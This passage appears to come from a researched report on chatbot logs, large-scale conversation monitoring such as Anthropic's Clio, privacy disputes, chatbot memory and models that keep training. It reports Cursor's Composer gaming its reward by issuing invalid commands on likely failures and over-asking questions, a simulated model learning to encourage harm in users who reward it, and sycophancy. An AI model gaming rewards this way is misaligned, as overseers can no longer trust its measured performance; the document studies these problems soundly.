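Meta ran safety filters when users created characters, during conversations and when it selected training data. If a new character failed any required check, the system rejected it, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. A new model also had to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad answers. But the published results by version do not include a rate of unsafe answers or any measure of whether people became lonelier, more dependent on the characters or better off, although Nie and colleagues say the product is meant to serve "social connections and well-being". The results do include false refusals, which fell on public prompts from 48.8 per cent in V9 to 20.4 per cent in V15, though elsewhere the same paper gives a fall from over 20 to under 5 per cent. Answering more requests is good for engagement,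 but without a matching count of harmful answers, an outsider cannot tell whether it also made the model less safe.

The paper is dated 3 March 2026, more than eleven months after V15. It gives the release dates, goals, signals and failures of each stage, which is much of what the proposed Reward Reports were meant to record, but it came too late to help anyone using or testing the characters at the time. Nie and colleagues do not say what Meta told the people in its A/B tests. A user in the V12 test group might have noticed that the character had become tiresome, but could not have found out that Meta had trained it towards a faulty score or that other people were talking to a different version.

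## 2024 to 2026: Logs, monitoring and the privacy of conversations

Meta's researchers could explain V12's failure because they had records of how they had trained each version and how it had performed. Explaining a single answer requires a record of the conversation, called a log. Developers also use logs to look for problems across millions of conversations. But logs contain what people have told the chatbot about their illnesses, quarrels and finances, and many of those people would rather the company deleted the logs.

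### What a log needs to contain

The woman asked about a second dose of painkiller on Monday, and the researcher got a different answer on Thursday. The table gives an invented record of Monday's conversation, which the company would store with the text of the question and answer.

| Field | Monday's entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and service | 7 September 2026, 20:14; phone app | Did this happen before or after a known change to that service? |
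| Snapshot | Version of 20 August, shown to the user as "Latest" | Which weights produced the answer? |
| System prompt | Version 318 | Which standing instructions applied? |
| Memory read | "Is a nurse; dislikes being lectured" | Did stored facts about the user affect the answer? |
| Documents retrieved | None | Did the chatbot repeat an error from a source? |
| Route and settings | Fast model; short thinking time; A/B test group B; temperature 0.7 | Did the user get a different model or setting from other people? |
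| Filter decisions | Medical filter scored the answer 0.41; it blocks at 0.50 | Did a filter check the answer, and how close did it come to stopping it? |
| Feedback | Thumbs-up at 20:16 | Did the user's reaction mark the answer as good? |
| Later training | Selected on 12 October; used for the snapshot of 2 November | Could this answer have influenced later versions? |

With this record, the company's engineers could load the August snapshot, restore the same prompt, memory and settings, and ask the question a few hundred times. They could then remove the memory and repeat the test. If the warning was missing from 60 per cent of answers with the memory and 2 per cent without it, they would know the main cause, but not how the weights had turned that memory into bad advice. The engineers would need to have kept the snapshot and the text of prompt 318, because the log only identifies them.

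The last two fields are especially important for a learning chatbot. In this example, the woman gave a thumbs-up before she had any doubts, and five weeks later the company used her conversation as training data. To fill in the final field, the company has to record which training sets include each conversation. Without that record, nobody can tell whether Monday's mistake was used to train November's model.

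### Checking a chatbot against its instructions

A randomised trial of a career chatbot suggests how much a complete set of logs can reveal. In two studies during 2025, young adults spent four days working through career questions, either with a chatbot built on GPT-4o or in an ordinary online form. In the larger study, chatbot users ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful about them than those who filled in the form.

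To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues examined all 17,930 messages between the chatbot and 185 participants. They released the resulting conference paper, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2027), in September 2026. Two people labelled 200 of the messages, noting for example whether the chatbot had praised the user, raised a doubt or asked for a decision. The researchers tested language models against these labels and then used the models to label the whole set. Finally, they compared the chatbot's behaviour with its system prompt.

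| Instruction in the larger study | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of replies |
| Finish with the scripted ending | Did so in 98% of sessions |
| Do not be overly agreeable | Praised or reassured the user in 51.7% of replies |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged the user in 1.2% of replies |

In the smaller study, which used a different prompt that did not ask for challenging questions, the chatbot challenged users in 1.1 per cent of its replies. The instruction to ask them therefore seems to have had no effect. The two human labellers often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but the rate is so low that this hardly affects the conclusion.

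Nepal and colleagues conclude that the chatbot followed only rules that somebody could check by counting. It broke some of those rules too. The prompt in the smaller study included an instruction to ask one question at a time, but the chatbot asked for several answers in 39 per cent of its replies. Compliance also declined within a session. Early on, 82 per cent of replies kept to the two-sentence limit, but only 62 per cent did after the fifteenth exchange. A test with short conversations would miss this decline.

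The amount of praise people received did not predict how they fared. But the more often the chatbot asked someone to make a decision, the more doubt that person reported at the end. This doesn't prove that the requests caused the doubt, because the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and hesitant people might have ended up doubtful anyway. The chatbot was following its prompt when it pushed for decisions, so an audit that checked only for broken rules would have missed the one behaviour associated with a worse outcome.

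The researchers could do this because the trial's team had written both prompts and stored every message. Someone studying ChatGPT from outside usually lacks the exact prompt and has at most a small collection of donated conversations.

### Watching millions of conversations

A popular chatbot has far more conversations than its developer's staff can read. The developer can run automatic classifiers on all of them, have people read a sample, and use a language model to summarise patterns across large groups of conversations.

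A classifier gives each message or conversation a score for a known type of problem, such as sexual content or fraud. Classifiers are fast and use little compute, but they miss problems their designers did not anticipate and make odd mistakes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs or discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

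Human readers can notice faults of tone and judgement that nobody has built a classifier for. But human readers are slow and expensive, and people may object to strangers reading their conversations. Anthropic designed Clio, a five-step system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, to find patterns in how people use Claude without anyone reading the conversations.

1. Extract features. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ordinary software records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
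2. Group. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Summarise. A language model reads a sample of the answers from each group and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details.
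4. Remove identifying detail. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description could identify a person, a small community or a particular organisation.
5. Arrange the results. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore by language, by size or by change over time.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices. Anthropic tested the stages separately and together.

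| What Anthropic tested | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of conversation summaries | 200 real conversations, checked by people | 96% accurate |
| Placement in groups | 5,904 placements, checked by people | About 3% wrong |
| Recovery of ordinary topics | 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages | 94% in the right one of 20 categories |
| Recovery of harmful topics | 19,488 artificial conversations | 84% in the right one of 18 categories |
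| Privacy | 5,000 real conversations | Private details in about 10% of conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the group descriptions |

These results are good, but Claude both wrote and sorted the artificial conversations, and real ones may be messier. The privacy result also depends on a model's judgement of what counts as private, which was right 98 per cent of the time on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

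Anthropic relaxes the privacy protections when it uses Clio to investigate abuse. It switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Clio once revealed a network of accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation had broken the rules, so a classifier that checked conversations one by one would probably have missed the network. After giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic also ran Clio to look for problems that its tests had not covered.

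Clio is poor at finding rare events because it reports only patterns that appear in many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also warned that it can't prove a harmful pattern is absent.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights and, in 2026, opened it to teams at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. Each team studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them and returned only group descriptions and totals. The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations. For METR's study, Anthropic chose a period that included a new model's release, so METR could compare conversations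 before and after it. The same method could help outsiders study changes in a chatbot's behaviour, using far more conversations than volunteers are likely to donate.

Nobody reads the conversations, so it's hard to spot a badly worded question. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial. Its descriptions also tend to favor the worst interpretation. A survey of harm that didn't offer "no problem" as an answer could therefore make a week of ordinary conversations look alarming.

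Anthropic reviewed all the group descriptions before the researchers saw them and removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent, mostly to hide ways around its safeguards. It could not veto findings for being embarrassing. The arrangement gave researchers better access, although Anthropic still chose the partners, held the data and ran the analysis.

Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an attacker could sometimes recover private details from the summaries in tests that used a local copy of Clio and invented medical conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is working on further protections, but considers such an attack impractical against the live system.

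### Counting rare signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. The last column below applies those estimates to the 800 million users given in eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate people per week |
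|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers should not be added together. For suicide, the share of messages includes both explicit and indirect signs, while the share of users includes only explicit ones. The figures are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress.

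OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates. Suppose that 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier correctly flags 630 of them, a recall of 90 per cent, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other users, or 999. Its precision, the share of flagged users who show the signs, is therefore only 39 per cent. If a small adjustment doubles the false alarm rate to 0.2 per cent, then even with the same users, the number flagged rises from 1,629 to 2,629.

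Reviewers can correct for false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to estimate. In this example the classifier misses 70 people among the more than 998,000 it did not flag, so reviewers would have to check about 14,000 unflagged users, on average, to find one. Almost all of that reading would intrude on people who had shown no sign of distress.

The warning signs may also be spread over many messages that each look harmless. OpenAI later added what it calls safety summaries to help ChatGPT detect risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time.

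Measuring change is even harder. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65 to 80 per cent compared with the version of 15 August. It did not publish the original rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many people still received a bad answer. Clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI also expects to keep revising its definitions and methods, and warned that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI could compare them by running the new classifier on old conversations, but only if it has kept those conversations.

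### Lee Luda, the New York Times and Project Lily

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda is an example of what can go wrong when a company keeps conversations and finds a new use for them. ScatterLab gave the chatbot the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. After complaints in January 2021 about its racist and homophobic remarks, the country's privacy regulator investigated how ScatterLab had built it.

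According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, the company trained the chatbot Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 people. It collected the messages through two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, and did not remove or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses. Lee Luda chose its replies from 100 million messages written by women in their twenties.

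ScatterLab pointed to a clause about "New Service Development" in the apps' terms. The regulator ruled that accepting this clause was not explicit consent, because users could not have guessed that it meant a chatbot. It also found that the company had posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with some first names and locations intact. In April 2021 the regulator fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, or roughly 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company had used.

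In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded people who sued ScatterLab up to 400,000 won each. It rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised the data well enough and that the training was scientific research. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal. In a separate case in January 2025, the regulator ordered the destruction of a model trained on unlawfully obtained payment data, according to IAPP's *South Korea’s PIPC flexes its muscles*.

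The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in the United States for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would normally delete, including those of people with no connection to the case. Windows Report's *OpenAI is fighting back The New York Times' data preservation demand* quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, that this "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made". Willison thought the order could drive paying customers to providers whose deletion policies no court had overridden.

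OpenAI and the news outlets later agreed to end the general duty to preserve chats from 26 September 2025, and the court approved the agreement in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

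Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and, for two years, hiding tools that could search them. The publishers had originally sought 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million, but OpenAI had reportedly redacted so much that the sample was unusable. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, they also alleged that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the lawsuit. OpenAI denies the accusations and says it was protecting users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). If the publishers are right about the 78 million, preparing anonymised logs for an investigation was less of a burden than OpenAI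 had argued.

Two months later, Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, revealed that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. Internal documents showed that part of their job was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. This work was useful after the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, and relying on thumbs-up clicks would not have worked as well. But one person who worked with the conversations did not think users knew that anyone was reading them.

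The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it admitted that some gets through. Reviewers may also see summaries of a user's memories, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). Memory may be the most useful field in a log for explaining a strange answer, but a summary of someone's job, family and health can identify them without a name. Opting out of training does not withdraw a user's earlier conversations. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. Under a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, the company that collects the data is responsible for informing people. Constantin (2026) applied that ruling to the ChatGPT reviews in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

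### How long to keep a conversation

Privacy advocates favour short retention because a company cannot leak, repurpose or hand over a conversation that it no longer has. Companies have used or kept conversations in ways their users did not expect. ScatterLab trained a chatbot on its users' messages, and a newspaper's lawsuit stopped OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT users' conversations. Removing names offers limited protection because people describe themselves when asking for help. People who expect a permanent record may also avoid asking about suicide or abuse.

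Investigators want companies to keep logs longer because harm is often discovered months later, when a family finds a transcript or a researcher notices a pattern. By then, a company with a short deletion schedule may have erased the evidence, including any that would clear it. If the company alone decides what to delete, it can destroy, deliberately or not, the records that others need to check its claims.

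Both sides have a good case, but they are often talking about different parts of the log. The snapshot, prompt version, route and filter settings reveal little about a user, so a company could keep them for years in a separate system log and delete the conversation text much sooner. If the woman with the painkiller question had saved her conversation, a reference number on it would let the company find the matching technical record. The log could also hold a code computed from the memory text with a secret key, to let the company later confirm which memory the chatbot had read without storing another copy. European law already requires some AI systems to keep logs automatically, though the legal minimum may not include all these fields.

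Studies like Nepal and colleagues' depend on the words themselves, so a system log would not be enough and restricted access is more useful. Nepal's group checked the messages for names and other direct identifiers, kept the full transcripts within the team and published only paraphrases. But it did send the text, without participants' identities, to outside companies' models for labelling, and those companies could keep it for a limited time, typically up to 30 days. Restricted access protects people from curious employees and careless publication, but it does not stop a court from demanding the data.

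Deletion dates limit that risk, provided someone can pause deletion for a particular complaint. The preservation order's main fault was that it covered everybody's logs. The later agreement was closer to a sensible compromise because it named particular accounts. Company policies still vary with commercial need. Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic did not train on consumers' conversations by default in 2024, but later began to do so unless they opted out, and extended its retention period to five years for those who didn't.

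Deleting a conversation does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. If the company erased the woman's conversation in December, the November snapshot would keep any effect of her thumbs-up, and the training field in the system log might be the only remaining evidence linking the conversation to that snapshot.

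## 2025 to 2026: Chatbots with memory and models that keep training

Memory is text that software adds to a conversation, so somebody can read it, correct it or leave it out, but nobody can do this with what a model learns through training, which is spread across its weights. Consumer chatbots now rely heavily on memory to adapt to individual users, while live weight updates remain rare. Both memory and weight updates can make a safety test out of date, because testers usually examine a chatbot before it has learned anything from its users.

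### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

The memory that OpenAI gave ChatGPT in April 2024 was a list of short notes, which ChatGPT wrote mainly when a user clearly asked it to remember something. The notes missed a lot and went out of date, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. In April 2025 the company added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and assembles a current picture of the user. OpenAI released a more capable version in June 2026. After a user's trip to Singapore, for example, it can change the note from a planned trip to a past one.

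When the user sends a message, the software picks out stored information that seems relevant and puts it in front of the model, whose input is then roughly

system prompt + custom instructions + selected memories + current conversation

Custom instructions are standing preferences that the user writes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that memories can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT determines what is relevant and does not search the user's history for every response. Memory can also affect a web search, for instance by adding the user's location or diet to the query, so two people who ask the same question may get answers based on different documents.

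Anthropic stores Claude's memory as short files arranged by topic, which Claude updates during conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude saves people's jobs and how they like to communicate, but by default does not save sensitive subjects such as health or religious beliefs. So Claude would not normally remember that the woman with the painkiller question had an illness, but it could remember that she was a nurse who disliked being lectured.

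| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A high-level summary that leaves out some details; an itemised list in the older version | Every topic file |
| What appears with an answer | "Sources", which may not show everything that shaped the answer | Links to past chats when Claude refers to them |
| Effect of deleting a chat | A separate saved memory can survive | Memories from the chat remain |
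| Sensitive subjects | May enter memory if the user mentions them | Not saved unless the user turns them on |
| Switching memory off | Past chats remain, and OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations | "Pause" keeps the memories unused; "reset" deletes them |

The two companies have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI is replacing an explicit list with a summary that it continually rewrites, which probably makes ChatGPT more useful but makes its memory harder to check. Anthropic has replaced a summary, updated once a day, with separate files that users can open. But according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation used to remove it from the summary too, and now users have to delete the memories separately.

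Removing a fact from ChatGPT can take several steps, because the same fact may be in a saved memory, the summary, an old chat, a file and an email. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up, but leaves the source in place. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days. Unless the user has opted out of training, OpenAI may also use remembered information to improve its models. A fact that the user could have deleted from memory can therefore end up in the weights of a later snapshot, where the user can't remove it.

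Few of these systems give anyone a reliable history of what the memory contained on a particular day. ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans. On Claude's plans for organisations, the audit log does not record members' edits to their memories. Administrators cannot browse the memories, although exports include them. This protects employees from their employer, but an employer investigating a strange answer may be unable to establish what was in Claude's memory at the time.

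Google lets users find, edit and delete information they have saved in Gemini, according to its *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. In June 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* reported that Google was preparing a button that would prompt Gemini to describe the information it had about a user. The button would make reviewing that information more convenient, but a chatbot's description of its memory is weaker evidence than the stored text, because the model can leave things out or get them wrong.

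### Two users of the same snapshot

To advertise the new memory, OpenAI published answers to the same prompts with and without it. One user asked what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the user to work out which parts were compatible. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and lights and recommended a particular trigger. In another example, a user in California asked for somewhere still serving takeaway food, and ChatGPT, using an out-of-date memory, suggested places that were open at 5:19 in the morning in Singapore.

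OpenAI chose these examples to promote a product, and they don't measure how often memory changes an answer. They do show that the change can be large, and a tester who opens a new account will see only the answer given without memory. This hardly matters for camera equipment, but Williams and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained on simulated users' approval could learn to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent who rewarded it. The model identified these users from descriptions of their background, and memory gives a commercial chatbot the same kind of description. Nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot uses them in this way, but a test on new accounts could not detect it.

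A tester could create accounts with invented memories, but there would be too many combinations to test them all. Ten facts, each present or absent, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different memories. Repeating the question 149 times for each memory, as in the painkiller example, would take 152,576 conversations. In practice, testers would have to choose a few likely profiles and might miss a dangerous one.

Invented memories may also be unrealistic. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on an online forum for AI safety research, relays the researcher Alex Mallen's argument that testers might match a real memory's size but would struggle to imitate the chains of cause and effect within it. For example, a chatbot might advise someone to confront a colleague, hear that it went badly, record that the colleague is hostile, and base its next advice on that record. Reproducing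 months of such exchanges before a release is probably impractical. Chu and colleagues could observe changes over time because real people had talked to their chatbot for four weeks.

Testers also can't easily exclude memory when they compare chatbot responses. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Even then, OpenAI may use limited context from outside the chat in rare, high-risk situations. That is sensible for someone at risk of suicide, but it means an old account and a new one could still get different responses in the conversations where safety testers most want to rule out the effects of memory.

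### Showing people a model's traits

A user can't tell from reading a memory what the model will do with it. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have tried to show this more directly by measuring a model's internal activity and charting it as traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy.

They start with activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. To measure sycophancy, they have the model answer questions under instructions to be sycophantic, then under instructions to be honest. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction, *v*, which stands for sycophancy. In the later of their two studies, the score for a conversation is

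score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where *a* is the activations at the last token of the user's message, a · v measures how far they point in the direction of *v*, and ‖v‖ is the length of *v*. The software can compute this before the model has written a word of its answer.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. The participants predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait, and about half then saw the chart. Their predictions differed significantly from the model's internal scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected more honesty and empathy, and less sycophancy, than the scores showed. Still, higher predictions went with higher scores for every trait.

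The participants made these predictions before anyone saw the chart, so the experiment couldn't show whether the chart improved them. Those who saw it were no more confident that they could foresee unintended behaviour, and they revised their prompts about as often as the others. They reported more trust in the chatbot at the end, 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13, but this is only weak evidence that the chart increased trust, because the change from each person's starting level did not differ significantly between the groups. If the chart did increase trust, that would be a little worrying, since nothing suggests that those who saw it understood the chatbot better.

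The follow-up study had a better design. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, recruited 246 people, each of whom had two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot built on a small Llama model. Nobody saw a chart in the first conversation. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and 80 saw a live one that changed after each message and pointed out the biggest shift. Afterwards they rated six traits, and the researchers compared the ratings with the model's average internal scores during the conversation:

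error = √( (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² )

Both ratings and scores ran from −1 to 1. Without a chart, people were off by about 0.6 to 0.7, and talking to the chatbot did not make them more accurate. Seeing either chart reduced the error by about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.36), and the live chart reduced it more than the fixed one did, by a similar amount (d = −0.32). Most of the benefit came in the harder case, a role-playing character. Only the people who saw no chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, although nothing suggested that they had improved.

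The live display brought people's judgements closer to the model's internal scores. It is less certain whether it helped them judge the chatbot's behaviour, because the researchers used the same scores to draw the chart and to mark the answers. People who watch a chart will tend to agree with it even where it is wrong. One participant ignored the display, read the replies and rated the chatbot as extremely empathetic, while its empathy score was negative throughout. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, though they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. The replies are what matter to a person who wants support.

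The researchers checked the scores against system prompts that asked for different levels of each trait, and the scores matched those levels well. But messages written to make the assistant more sycophantic moved the sycophancy score by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.66 for empathy. A display of this kind might therefore have shown little during an episode like the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering. It also requires access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to provide.

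### Learning from what users say next

Users rarely rate a chatbot's replies, but they react to them in some way in almost every conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, introduced two ways to train a model on these reactions.

One uses the user's follow-up message to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer. If somebody replies "I meant the novel, not the film", the model can write the answer it should have given, and training can then favour the rewritten version over the original. The other uses a reward model that also takes account of a "persona", a description of the user drawn from earlier conversations. With the notation used for ordinary reward models, the score changes from

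r(x, answer) to r(x, answer, persona)

so the same answer can earn a high score for one user and a low score for another. Both methods beat strong alternatives at personalisation and at following instructions. The training conversations came from WildChat, a public collection, so this was batch training on stored text.

The persona complicates inspection more than the other innovation does. An auditor who obtains an ordinary reward model can test whether it gives flattering answers higher scores. If the score depends on the persona, the model may favor flattery only for some users, and the auditor has to find out which ones. The approach could also reduce flattery by learning that a particular user prefers blunt criticism.

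### A model that learned every night

Most experiments on learning from users last only a few rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models for up to a simulated year. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights worked as a shopping assistant, attempting 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted as good. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, while the original weights stayed frozen. On 50 test tasks that it never trained on, the model initially scored about 13 out of 100.

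| Who chose the lessons | Simulated users | Mean score on day 14 | Longer course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge that knew the true result | Plain-spoken | 63.2 | 61 after a year, in a separate run |
| The model itself | Plain-spoken | 27.0 | Had averaged 55 on day 7 |
| The model, after hearing the user's reaction | Plain-spoken | 23.1 | 5 after a year, in separate runs |
| Nobody; no learning | Plain-spoken | 14.2 | – |
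| A separate model reading the user's reaction | Realistic | 22.5 | Three of five runs collapsed after the first night |
| An improved reader that waits for a clear verdict | Realistic | 45.1 | 14.7 on day 60 |

When the model judged its own work, it at first learned about as fast as it did with the true results, then lost most of its gains. The separate reader failed for a different reason. In one case the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score, so the model trained on the failed attempt. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader, the model trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those runs ended with a score of 3 or less. The collapsed models had mostly stopped buying anything.

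The improved reader first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. This check cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups misread as success from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent, but it also rejected many genuine approvals, leaving about two lessons a day. Four of the five runs did well for two weeks and then got worse, although very few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp could not explain the decline.

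In another experiment, the assistant handled customer service for people who could not see whether it had changed their booking or order. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The reader understood them correctly, but 80 per cent of the lessons it accepted were failures. After training on them, a model with 1.7 billion weights completed 4 per cent of its test tasks, down from 23 per cent. Even lessons chosen with perfect knowledge of the outcomes lowered its score to 13 per cent. About three quarters of those lessons concerned airlines, where the model was already strongest, and it improved on airline tasks but got worse at the rest.

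Consumer chatbots are often in the same position as that customer-service assistant. The woman who asked about painkillers gave a thumbs-up two minutes after receiving dangerous advice, when she couldn't have known it was wrong. Kongsilp's numbers shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT, because the models were tiny, all the users were simulated, and the shopping model learned little more than to complete a purchase. The main lesson about feedback should still carry over, because a chatbot can't learn from a user's reaction something the user didn't know, however well it reads that reaction.

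Kongsilp had in mind models that learn on a phone or laptop, so that conversations never leave the device. That would solve many of the privacy problems with logs. It would also give every user a different set of weights, which the developer could not inspect without asking the user to send them.

### Products that already train on live use

The clearest commercial example is still Cursor's programming model, Composer. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described the model's very fast batch retraining in March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that in each five-hour cycle the company turned billions of tokens of use into rewards, adjusted the weights, ran automated tests and released the new version if it found no significant decline. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 per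 cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also found two ways to cheat. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, who complain when the work isn't done. Their argument is partly right, but they caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and a polite user might have answered the questions without complaining.

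No public evidence from 2026 shows a large consumer chatbot changing its weights during conversations. In January the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the weights of deployed chatbots as fixed between releases, and the current OpenAI and Anthropic help pages describe memory as stored information. But companies do not have to publish their training schedules, so a company could start retraining a consumer chatbot daily without outsiders knowing.

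There are good reasons to want models that learn. A programming assistant trained in January has no information about software released in March, and it may repeat a mistake that its user has corrected many times. Learning could make chatbots safer too. According to the forum essay, a developer who sees a model misbehave in an unfamiliar situation could retrain it quickly, which might be more robust than the usual fix of adding a line to the system prompt. Memory stored in plain language would also give monitors more to read. A rule that froze every chatbot for a year would keep test results current, but it would also leave faults uncorrected.

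### Why a safety test expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary programming assistant whose weights change as people use it. The assistant soon differs from the version described in its safety report. At first it refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant gradually learns to give in when someone objects, although nobody has attacked it or decided to relax the rule. Training to refuse harmful requests and training to be helpful change the same weights, so further training can overwrite earlier safeguards.

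A developer can test every version, as Cursor does. Automated tests can keep up with a five-hour cycle, but careful outside testing can't. If an outside evaluation takes three weeks, the developer could release about 100 versions before it is finished. If the live system is tested continuously, the test questions may enter the training data, and the model may learn how to pass.

Small changes also add up. Imagine that each version gives harmful answers 0.1 percentage points more often than the last, starting from 1 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, detecting the first step takes

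n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.011 × 0.989) / (0.011 − 0.01)² ≈ 163,000

prompts for each version. After 100 such steps the rate is 11 per cent, and the same formula gives only 85 prompts for a comparison with the original. A developer who compares each version only with the one before could approve all 100.

The argument is weaker for a chatbot whose weights change only when the company releases a new snapshot, because testers can then test a fixed model. But memory already causes a milder form of the problem, because test results that are accurate for a new user become less informative as the chatbot stores more memories about that user.

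### Limits, logs and readable updates

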